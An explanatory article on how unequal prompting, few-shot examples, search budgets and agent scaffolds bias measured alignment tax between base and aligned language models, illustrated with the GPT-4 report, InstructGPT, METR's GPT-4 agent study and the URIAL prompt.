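# Unequal elicitation effort in comparisons of base and aligned language models

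## What an alignment tax estimate compares

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It can teach skills such as mathematics. It can also teach the model to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences or refuse harmful requests, and a model trained in any of these ways is called an aligned model. The best-known method for producing one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank the model's answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings, and they then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

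*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on text that includes other language models' outputs. Such a base model may already behave in some ways like an assistant, so comparing it with its aligned version would capture only part of what alignment does.

Alignment can make a model less capable. The alignment tax is the base model's score on a capability test minus the aligned model's score on the same test, so a negative tax means the aligned model scored higher. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models that are better at the task in hand. Some recent papers use the phrase for something other than a difference in capability scores. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses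 it for the loss of variety in an aligned model's answers, and *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the way training a model towards one value shifts its other values.

### Scores depend on elicitation

Each score in the subtraction depends on the evaluator as well as the model. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show a skill it has, such as wording the prompt, adding solved examples, choosing how the model samples its words, letting it reason before answering, allowing several attempts, or fine-tuning it on the task. The elicitation budget is the amount of this effort allowed, measured in prompts tried, labelled examples, tokens, computation or working time.

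Base models make the problem easy to see, because they continue a text and have had no training in answering requests. Ouyang and colleagues chose some examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to illustrate this. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. Web pages often put one exercise after another, so these are reasonable continuations. They are very poor evidence about whether GPT-3 can read code, and in fact it answered the code question about half the time.

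The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the question so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. The choice of prompt still matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests the inclinations of base models, averages its results over several prompts and both orders of the answer options, because a single prompt could strongly bias a model towards "A" or "B".

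A model has at least two scores worth knowing. Its default performance is the score it gets when someone uses it as an ordinary user would, without tuning. Its best achievable performance is the highest score it can reach under a stated set of permitted methods. Which of the two a tax estimate should use is a separate dispute. An evaluator who makes some effort usually obtains a score between them, and the shortfall is the best achievable score minus the score obtained.

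### The shortfall identity

Each obtained score is the best achievable score minus a shortfall. Put that into the definition of the tax:

measured tax = (best base score − base shortfall) − (best aligned score − aligned shortfall)

Rearranged, this becomes:

**measured tax = best-achievable tax + aligned shortfall − base shortfall**

Under-eliciting the aligned model inflates the estimated alignment tax, while under-eliciting the base model shrinks it and may make a real loss look like a gain. If both models score below what they can achieve by the same amount, the errors cancel, however large they are. This holds exactly for expected scores, but a real test has a limited number of questions, so chance adds further error.

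Nobody can observe a shortfall directly. An evaluator who finds a better prompt learns that the shortfall was at least as large as the improvement, but not whether it has reached zero. One-sided effort can still support a conclusion if it favors the model that scores worse. Suppose an evaluator has tuned elicitation for the aligned model about as far as it will go and has done nothing for the base model. The aligned model's shortfall is then near zero, so the measured tax can only be too low. A measured loss is therefore real, but a measured gain could come entirely from neglecting the base model. If the effort went to the base model instead, the measured tax can only be too high, so a gain is trustworthy and a loss is not.

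An invented example shows how much the estimate can vary. Suppose a base model scores 40 by default and 70 after tuning, while its aligned version scores 66 by default and 72 after tuning. The table lists the four taxes an evaluator could report.

| Invented scores | Aligned model by default (66) | Aligned model tuned (72) |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model by default (40)** | −26 | −32 |
| **Base model tuned (70)** | +4 | −2 |

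Only the cell in which the evaluator tuned the base model but not the aligned model shows a loss. If the tuned scores are the best achievable, the default shortfall is 30 points for the base model and 6 for the aligned model, and every cell follows from the identity. For example, when neither model is tuned, the estimate is −2 + 6 − 30 = −26. The two cells in which only one model was tuned differ by 36 points, the sum of the shortfalls, even though the models themselves are the same in every cell.

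A published estimate may cover only one prompting condition. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) measures its alignment tax zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the score of a version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.22 to 65.50 when the strength of alignment went from 0 to 2.0. The same change lowered the score of a version of Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.3 points. The zero-shot scores alone cannot establish whether Qwen's 16.7-point drop is entirely a loss of mathematical skill or partly a shortfall that a few examples would remove.

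### The same prompt can leave different shortfalls

Giving both models an identical prompt equalises the effort but not the shortfalls, since the prompt may suit one model much better than the other. Aligned models usually work inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, whereas base models usually get plain text.

Prompt format has complicated this comparison in two recent papers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used the same format for base models and their post-trained versions, and the format changed a post-trained model's labels about as much as switching to a neighbouring model did. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements, could evaluate its base model only through plain text completion. That format measures chat models inaccurately, so the paper reports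 the base figure as a description and does not treat the comparison between base and aligned models as validated.

Sometimes an evaluator can rule out a format mismatch by testing both models in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) did this on a task of predicting human decisions in games. Base models beat their aligned versions 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's chat template, which the base models had never seen in training. A format mismatch is therefore unlikely to explain the base models' advantage. Predicting people's choices is not a standard capability test, and the check doesn't cover any other part of elicitation, but it is easy to run and isn't specific to games.

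### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the same model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, a tax of −0.3 points. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so its 13.3-point fall amounts to four answers, and the 12-point rise on the AMC 12 mathematics contest amounts to three. Changes of that size on so few questions are weak evidence. The largest set, 1,080 questions from a medical self-assessment programme, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, but the average gives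 it the same weight as a 25-question contest. Weighting by question instead of by exam turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of roughly a quarter of a point. Both figures are close to zero, so OpenAI's conclusion about the average holds, at least for the way it asked the questions.

Each multiple-choice prompt contained solved questions with sample explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before giving a letter. OpenAI refined this procedure on a separate set of practice exams before running the test exams, but the report does not specify which of the two models it used. The RLHF model is the natural guess, because the headline exam results came from it. If that guess is right, the base model probably had the larger shortfall and the best-achievable tax is somewhat above −0.3. The difference may well be small, because solved examples are the kind of help a base model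 needs.

For the free-response questions, however, the prompt was mostly a plain request in the style of an instruction. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to compare the two models "on an even footing", since its method probably favoured a model that can follow instructions. In the terms of the identity, the base shortfall was likely to be large, but its size was unknown. OpenAI's base-versus-RLHF table therefore covers only the multiple-choice parts, which seems the right decision. A free-response figure would probably have shown a large gain from alignment, and readers could not have told how much of it came from the wording of the request.

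### Two early measurements

The following measurements come from models far behind current ones, and the scores have no bearing on present systems, but the set-ups show how early the problem appeared.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measures the alignment tax in its simplest test by running the same model with and without a prompt. The prompt, used in place of alignment training, is 4,600 words long and contains fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. The formatting of the Lambada passages (spacing, punctuation, capital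 letters) changed scores much more than the prompt did.

The two conditions differed in more than the long prompt. When the researchers used the prompt, they also framed each task as a conversation. In the coding tests, the assistant's reply opened with a claim that it had already tested the function and knew it was correct, while the model without the prompt had no such lead-in. Both conditions used the same sampling settings, and the paper notes that nobody had optimised them.

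The identity gives an odd result here. Both conditions use the same model with the same weights, so an evaluator free to choose any prompt would reach the same best score in either. The best-achievable tax is zero by construction, and the whole measured tax, or bonus, is a difference between two shortfalls. (This does not apply to the further versions that Askell and colleagues fine-tuned to imitate the prompted model, since fine-tuning changes the weights.)

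At about the same time, Ouyang and colleagues did train aligned models, called InstructGPT, by applying supervised training and then RLHF to GPT-3. The first version performed worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, which they described as an alignment tax. They reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter version trained this way.

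The researchers treated the models evenly on the public datasets. They used one prompt format per task for all the models and ran most tasks both zero-shot and few-shot. Their published scores are therefore enough to redo the invented table with real numbers. DROP is a reading test that involves some arithmetic and is scored by word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Its few-shot prompt included four additional passages with their questions. Each tax here is the difference between two published scores.

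| DROP scores, 2022 | InstructGPT zero-shot (15.23) | InstructGPT few-shot (33.34) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3 zero-shot (27.53)** | +12.3 | −5.8 |
| **GPT-3 few-shot (35.27)** | +20.0 | +1.9 |

Alignment appears to have lowered the score by 12.3 points when neither model was given examples, and by 1.9 when both were. A comparison that gave examples to only one model could have reported a loss of 20 points or a gain of almost 6. The aligned model gained more from the examples, 18.1 points against 7.7 for GPT-3, which is the opposite of the invented case and of what base models' reputation for needing help would suggest. A likely reason, which the paper does not test, is that InstructGPT tended to answer in fuller sentences and lost points for the extra words until it was given examples of short answers.

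Results differed on other datasets. The tax on SQuADv2, another reading test, went from 4.5 points zero-shot to −0.2 few-shot, while the tax on French-to-English translation fell only from 4.6 to 3.2. Few-shot scores are not the best achievable scores either, and a longer search for prompts might have changed any of these figures again.

In the human preference tests, which don't measure the tax, only the base model got extra help. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to place before the user's request that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, and the tests used the text with the best reward model score. People preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with this text 71% of the time.

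## How unequal search effort changes the estimate

The two researchers who each spent an hour looking for text to put before requests to GPT-3 kept the best text they found. Most prompt searches also keep the best of several tries, which raises the reported score even though the model's weights stay the same. An evaluator who tries more prompts is more likely to find one that suits the model, so two evaluators can report different scores for the same model only because one searched longer.

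### The expected best of n tries

Suppose a model's scores on different prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each prompt's score is independent of the rest. The best of n prompts then has an expected score of:

**mean + standard deviation × m(n), where m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx**

Here x is a prompt's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. The normal density φ(x) describes how likely a given prompt is to fall at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 prompts all fall below x. We multiply by n because any of the prompts could be the highest.

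*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n such values, which is 3.078 standard deviations for ten values and 4.498 for fifty. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the highest value is expected to be half that distance above the mean, as Cook explains in a companion post. This makes m(10) about 1.54 and m(50) about 2.25. Multiplying each by 3 points gives the expected advantage of the best prompt over the average one.

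| Prompts tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected best, in points above the mean** | 0 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

Trying ten prompts instead of one gains 4.6 points, and trying another forty gains only 2.1 more. If both models have this spread, an evaluator who tries ten prompts on the aligned model and one on the base model lowers the measured alignment tax by 4.6 points, whereas trying fifty on one and ten on the other shifts it by 2.1. The error is largest when one model is tested with very few prompts, and trying a handful more on that model would remove much of it.

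In a real search, ten rewordings of one prompt resemble each other, so they count as fewer than ten independent tries. A prompt also occasionally fails completely, which a normal distribution with a 3-point spread would almost never produce. The table therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the effect and shouldn't be used to correct a published score.

### Real gains and selection noise

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator knows each prompt's true score. A real test has a limited number of questions, so a prompt can score well by luck. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error on a 200-question test is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. Suppose the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and picks the one that scores highest on the test. If the errors are independent, that prompt's score will be too high by about 1.54 standard errors,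 or 5 points, on average.

None of those 5 points is a real gain. The model's shortfall in the shortfall identity is now negative, because the reported score is higher than the best score the model can achieve. A higher score from a new prompt shows that a model was under-elicited only if the improvement holds on new questions.

The five-point figure assumes that each prompt is tested on its own set of 200 questions. Normally all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this effect in a model of prompt selection. Two prompts' scores can differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If any two of the ten equally good prompts disagree on 10% of questions, the noise in each prompt's standing relative to the others is √(0.05 / 200),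 or 1.6 points. (The 0.05 is half the disagreement rate, since the noise in a difference comes equally from both prompts.) The winner then looks about 2.4 points too good instead of 5.

Searching equally hard for both models doesn't guarantee that these errors cancel. If the base model's answers change more from prompt to prompt, so that two prompts disagree on 30% of questions, its winning prompt scores 4.2 points too high. The aligned model's winning prompt scores only 2.4 points too high, so the measured tax is 1.8 points too high.

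In practice, prompts' scores differ because of both quality and luck. In Hu and Tang's model, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of true quality and e is the spread of the noise. With a true spread of 3 points and noise of 3.2, the best of ten prompts appears to be 6.8 points above the average prompt, but its true lead is 3.1. If shared questions cut the noise to 1.6, the apparent lead is 5.2 and the true lead is 4.1. A noiseless test would have picked a prompt with a true lead of 4.6, so noise both inflates the reported score and leads the evaluator to a worse prompt.

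### Separate validation questions

The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions, the validation set, and report its score on another set that played no part in the choice. A prompt that won by luck on the validation questions is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the test questions, so the bias disappears. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4's exam scores when it refined its method on practice exams. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary machine learning, where separate data also guards against a model that has memorised its training examples. Changing a prompt doesn't change the model, so the only purpose of the split is to keep the selection from biasing the final score.

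Leaderboards that rank many models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) argues that the top model's score tends to be too high even on private benchmarks, where the test questions are secret, because the error comes from sampling noise rather than access to the questions.

Hu and Tang measured how large the bias can become. They had small, already post-trained Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The models kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed selection set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, final scores were 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a test of sorting messages from bank customers, a model selecting on 16 questions appeared to improve by 12.5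 points but actually got 0.6 points worse.

The 16 questions used in these runs are too few for a publishable estimate of the alignment tax, but evaluators often tune prompts on small samples. The runs show why the tuning score should not be used to calculate the tax. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used for tuning removed the average bias. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points because a 64-question test is noisy. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

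The bias is smaller on larger tests. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven instruction-tuned models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score. Much of that gap is probably a real advantage, since the reference score is for a rule that picks among the shortlisted prompts almost at random, only slightly favoring the better ones. Choosing the best prompt on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest gives a better measure of the bias. Over ten such splits, this lowered the average scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points. An error of that size would not matter to someone choosing a prompt, but it is more than twice the 0.3-point gain from RLHF that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

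### Reporting scores as a function of effort

A validation set removes the luck from a search, but searching longer still gives an advantage. To address this, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting a curve instead of a single number. The curve shows the best validation score a researcher should expect after one try, two tries, and so on up to the number actually made. The paper is about hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a researcher fixes before training a model, but the method works equally well if each try is a prompt.

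It needs no extra experiments. If an evaluator draws n prompts at random, the probability that the best of them scores v or less is the probability that all of them do:

**P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one prompt ≤ v)ⁿ**

The right-hand side can be estimated from the scores already collected. Suppose five prompts scored 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. Four of the five scored 66 or less, so the chance that two random draws both score 66 or less is 0.8², or 0.64, and the chance that the better one scores 70 is 0.36. Repeating this calculation for the other scores gives an expected best score of 66.3 for two tries, compared with 64.4 for one try and 70 for the best of the five prompts.

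This can partly correct an alignment tax study with unequal search effort. An evaluator who tried fifty prompts on the aligned model but only five on the base model can use the curve to find the aligned model's expected score at five prompts, and compare the two models there. The evaluator still can't tell how the base model would have scored with fifty.

Dodge and colleagues tested the idea on a task of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. They made 50 random tries each with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a more complex convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten tries. The network was ahead for larger budgets, and its best score after 50 tries was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. Two researchers could therefore have honestly published opposite conclusions about which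 method was better, depending on how many tries each had made.

Later work has mostly concerned how far to trust the curves. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased replacement. In the five-prompt example, the original formula gives 66.3 because it allows the same prompt to be drawn twice, while averaging over pairs of different prompts gives 66.8. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that curves based on too few tries can contradict each other without any sign that something is wrong, and worked out how to put exact confidence bands around them. Bands of this general kind can be very wide. In one case in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands that assumed nothing about the shape of the scores were uninformative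 beyond 8 tries, even though they were computed from 48. That paper's own method assumes a particular shape near the best settings, which keeps its estimates informative for more tries and lets it extrapolate beyond the tries already made. It is unclear whether prompts have any such regular shape.

All of this assumes that the tries are random draws, but people usually look at what went wrong and adjust the prompt. Each try then depends on the last one, so the formula no longer strictly applies.

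### Equal tries can leave unequal shortfalls

Two models given the same number of tries, or the same prompt, may still have unequal shortfalls. In the film-review experiment, a limit of ten tries each would have stopped the neural network while it was still improving and logistic regression after it had nearly levelled off. Dodge and colleagues found a more extreme case when they compared three ways of feeding word representations to a classifier. The least computationally demanding was best with under two hours of computation, another was best between roughly six hours and a day, and the most demanding was best after ten days.

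Two language models can differ in the same way if one is more sensitive to its prompt. Suppose the base model's scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 6 points and the aligned model's with a standard deviation of 2. The permitted methods allow 100 prompts, and the evaluator tries ten on each model. Using the values of m(n) above, the base model's expected best score is 5.8 points lower than it would be with 100 prompts, and the aligned model's is 1.9 points lower. By the shortfall identity, the measured tax is 3.9 points too low, even though the evaluator treated the two models identically. The evaluator would have to try more than 40 prompts on the base model to reduce its shortfall to 1.9 points.

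The bias can also work against the aligned model. On the reading test DROP, InstructGPT gained more than twice as much from solved examples as GPT-3 did, so an evaluator who searched too little would have underestimated InstructGPT. It would be better to continue with each model until further tries stop helping on the validation questions than to set a fixed number of tries. This is only a rule of thumb, since a search can stall for a long time before someone has a better idea.

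Dodge and colleagues doubted that there is any simple way to make such comparisons fair. The range of settings worth trying differs between models, so ten tries on one are not equivalent to ten on another. The sensible starting points for a popular model also come from years of other people's experience, which nobody counts as part of the search budget. This seems especially relevant to aligned models, because far more people write prompts for chat assistants than for base models, and an evaluator's first attempt at prompting an aligned model already benefits from their experience.

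### Units of effort

An elicitation budget can be counted in several ways, and a comparison that is even in one unit can be very uneven in another. The film-review experiment gave each method 50 tries. One try took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, so all 50 tries of logistic regression took as long as two of the neural network. The hardware also differed, since logistic regression ran on an ordinary processor and the neural network ran on a graphics chip.

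Tries are easy to count and report, but of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% stated the number of tries. Tries also vary in effort, since changing a comma in a prompt and rewriting the prompt from scratch each count as one.

Labelled examples matter because an evaluator can use them as solved examples in the prompt, as training data, or as validation questions. When the number of scored answers is limited, testing each prompt on more questions means testing fewer prompts. Hu and Tang ran an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA with a limit of 1,000 scored answers. With 256 validation questions for each full test, it found only three candidate prompts before reaching the limit and did a tenth as much revising as it did with 16 questions. The true gains were about the same, but the reported gains were far larger with 16 questions.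 On a question-sorting test, the reported improvement with 16 questions was 38.8 points, while the real improvement was 19.2.

Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes. Zhang and colleagues set their tuning budgets in tokens, from 500,000 to 6.5 million. Tokens are a fairly good unit for comparing a base model with its aligned version, because the two are normally the same size, so a token takes about the same computation in each. Token counts leave out the evaluator's labour. Working time includes it, but someone who has spent months with base models can do much more in an hour than someone who has not.

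### Compute-equivalent gain

Another approach is to measure the effect of the effort instead of its amount. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called compute-equivalent gain. They measure a model's score with and without a technique, such as adding solved examples to the prompt, then estimate how much training computation the developer would have needed to reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is that estimate divided by the computation actually used to train the model. If the technique helps as much as training with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

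This measure makes results on different tests comparable. Ten points on a hard mathematics test may represent much more progress than ten points on an easy quiz, but a ratio of computation puts both on one scale. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the techniques surveyed typically had gains of between 5 and 30 on the benchmarks they were relevant to. Few-shot prompting had a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and a smaller gain on other benchmarks. An evaluator who gives solved examples to only one of two models may therefore give it an advantage that would otherwise take more than 26 times the pretraining computation.

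Davidson and colleagues also applied the measure to InstructGPT, and its value varied widely between tests. On human preference ratings, they estimated the gain from fine-tuning and RLHF at more than 3,900, but they call this overly optimistic because the training optimised for preference. On one truthfulness test and two summarisation tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which implies a gain of more than 130. On many other language tests, they found no gain.

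Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their ratios are lower bounds, taken from cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio is also unreliable when extra training hardly improves the score, because C′ then becomes extremely large. One of their estimates for a mathematics benchmark was 1.2 million, and they say that some of the figures in that set seem implausibly high. The ratio has no clear meaning for tasks that a plain language model can't attempt at all, such as operating a computer.

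### METR's comparison of GPT-4 agents

The best-documented case of uneven effort between a base model and its post-trained versions involves that sort of task. In March 2024, METR, a research organisation formerly known as ARC Evals, published a study of how much post-training and later improvements add to a model's performance as an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by taking actions with tools. METR wanted to know how much more dangerous a model might become if someone put further work into it after a safety evaluation. It tested the GPT-4 base model, the version OpenAI released in March 2023 and the June 2023 update. All three are far behind current models, and their scores matter here only for comparing them with each other.

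The 195 tasks, in 12 families, included solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, building a small web service, answering difficult science questions with web access, and making rough numerical estimates. METR limited each attempt to 500,000 tokens, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and performance had stopped rising by that point.

A model needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold, to act as an agent. METR built four of them:

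- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" scaffold added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and aids to structured reasoning.
- The last one kept all of those tools and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked one.

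The base model ran only in the basic scaffold, with an adjusted prompt that demonstrated how an agent behaves. It completed 5±2% of the tasks (95% confidence interval). The June 2023 model completed 30±6% in the same scaffold and 38±6% with all the tools and the reward model. The increase from 30% to 38%, which came from METR's own work, was not statistically significant.

The 25-point difference between the base model and the June 2023 model is an alignment tax of −25, as the term is used here. (METR's introduction gives the difference as 26, presumably because of rounding.) The two intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. Selection noise is probably not a large part of it either, because METR did not use these tasks while developing its agents. With a simple scaffold and a little time for prompting, an evaluator got much better agent work out of the post-trained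 model. This supports METR's conclusion that models should be trained in instruction following and basic agent skills before anyone evaluates them for danger.

METR's comparison is weak evidence about what the base model could do. Both models had the same number of tokens, but METR did not spend equal working time on them. Its four scaffolds roughly followed its progress over the previous year, whereas it spent only "a day or two" improving the base model's prompt. METR acknowledges that the base model could probably have done better, which would have narrowed the gap.

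If the rise to 38% was real, the June 2023 model had a shortfall of at least 8 points in the basic scaffold. By the shortfall identity, the two models have equal best scores only if the base model can improve by at least 33 points, from 5% to at least 38%. That is a lot to expect from better prompts alone, so post-training probably did make GPT-4 a better agent under any budget limited to prompting. But METR did not fine-tune the base model on examples of agent work or give it the better scaffolds, so the study can't distinguish new skill from skill the base model already had but did not show.

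The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. For some task families, METR first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a later post-trained model, and kept the family only if that agent had some success. METR did not use a base model to select tasks in this way. The 25 points are also the effect of everything OpenAI did to the model after pretraining, which may have included practice at using tools as well as training to be helpful and harmless.

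METR found that the difference was about as large as the improvement from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. Davidson and colleagues used uncertain public estimates to conclude that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so one might describe OpenAI's post-training as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Uneven effort affects this comparison too, because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have made the older model look worse than it was.

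METR also tried two publicly available agent designs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same GPT-4 model. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, which METR took as a sign that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily reduce performance. If that can happen to a model trained to follow instructions, 5% after a day or two of prompting is probably not the highest score a base model can reach.

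## Prompt wording and worked examples

METR's adjusted prompt for the GPT-4 base model demonstrated how an agent behaves. A few-shot prompt similarly demonstrates how to answer an ordinary test question. Suppose a prompt contains three arithmetic problems, each followed by the word "Answer" and a number, and then a fourth problem followed by "Answer" alone. A base model predicts how a text continues, and the examples make a number the most likely continuation. The model can infer the task (solve the problem), the format (a bare number) and where an answer stops (at the end of the line) from the examples.

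Evaluators can easily overlook where the output should stop. After solving the fourth problem, a base model will usually make up a fifth, because that continues the list. If the prompt contains examples, the evaluator knows what the start of a new problem looks like and can cut the output there. Without examples there is no reliable place to cut, so a program that takes the last number in the output as the answer may mark a correct solution wrong because the model kept writing.

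Examples of this sort teach the model little or no arithmetic. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research by Min and colleagues, who found that examples work mainly through their style and format, and that the truth of their answers matters much less.

An aligned model has already learned to treat a question as a request, answer it and stop, so examples often add less. They can also hurt performance, either by shifting the model away from well-balanced behaviour it learned in training or because plain-text examples differ from the chat template it was trained on. But the DROP scores showed that an aligned model can also gain more from examples than its base model does. The same five examples may therefore remove a large shortfall from one model and none from the other.

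### URIAL

Lin and colleagues wanted to know how much prompting alone could improve a base model's answers. When given an instruction without examples, base models tended to repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or give answers that people found incoherent or unhelpful. The researchers suspected that the models still contained the knowledge needed for a good answer.

Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat, an aligned model from 2023, answer 1,000 instructions. At each token of each answer, they gave its base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These mostly related to style or safety, such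 as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the base and aligned models agreed more as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

However, the base model was given the aligned model's preceding words at every step. The test shows that it could continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of correctness on tasks where every step counts. In a long calculation, one different token in twenty is enough to make the result wrong.

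The researchers then built a prompt called URIAL, which supplies the missing style. It opens by describing a helpful, honest assistant that may decline some requests. This description is adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Three invented questions with answers follow. In the first, someone asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests calmer ways to deal with the theft. The second is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third is about common types of renewable energy. All the answers open with a greeting, and the last two use numbered points. The prompt stays the same for every question and is 671 words long, compared with 4,600 for the one Askell and colleagues had used two years earlier.

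For the test, Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful or provocative requests for safety. The table gives the average of the six ratings. In the first column of scores, the base model got only the question in a simple template.

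| Average rating | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7b** | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| **Mistral-7b** | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| **Llama-2-70b** | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The tuned Llama models had gone through RLHF, and the tuned Mistral model through supervised training on instructions. If these ratings were scores on a capability test, the alignment tax for Llama-2-70b would be −1.34 without examples and +0.07 with them. A prompt of about 1,000 tokens turned a large apparent gain from alignment into a slight loss. Without examples, the base model scored 1.50 for safety and the tuned one 5.00. That difference, which doesn't reflect ability, accounts for 44% of the gap in the averages.

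The style of the examples mattered more than how closely they matched the question. A few plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7b's score only from 2.90 to 3.18. Examples chosen separately for each question from a collection of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, and the three fixed examples in the URIAL style raised it to 4.33. The choice of examples within that style made little difference, since another set of three gave Mistral-7b 4.64 instead of 4.63. Llama-2-70b reached 4.62 with a single example.

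Longer prompts were not always better. With eight examples, Llama-2-7b's safety rating rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five ratings all fell.

### Limits of the URIAL comparison

Lin and colleagues gave their examples only to the base models. The tuned models ran with the system prompts their developers recommended, and nobody searched for better ones. By the shortfall identity, any remaining shortfall in a tuned model makes the measured tax too high, so the small losses for Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b are not good evidence that tuning made either model worse. Human judges compared answers to 100 instructions and called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70b pairs ties. Among the remaining pairs, URIAL won about twice as often as it lost.

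The settings also differed. All the models picked the most probable token at each step, but the researchers applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 only to the base models. The penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, and they added it because base models can fall into loops. This is sensible for a base model, but it is also elicitation effort that the tuned models did not receive. The researchers acknowledge that some aligned models might have done better with other settings.

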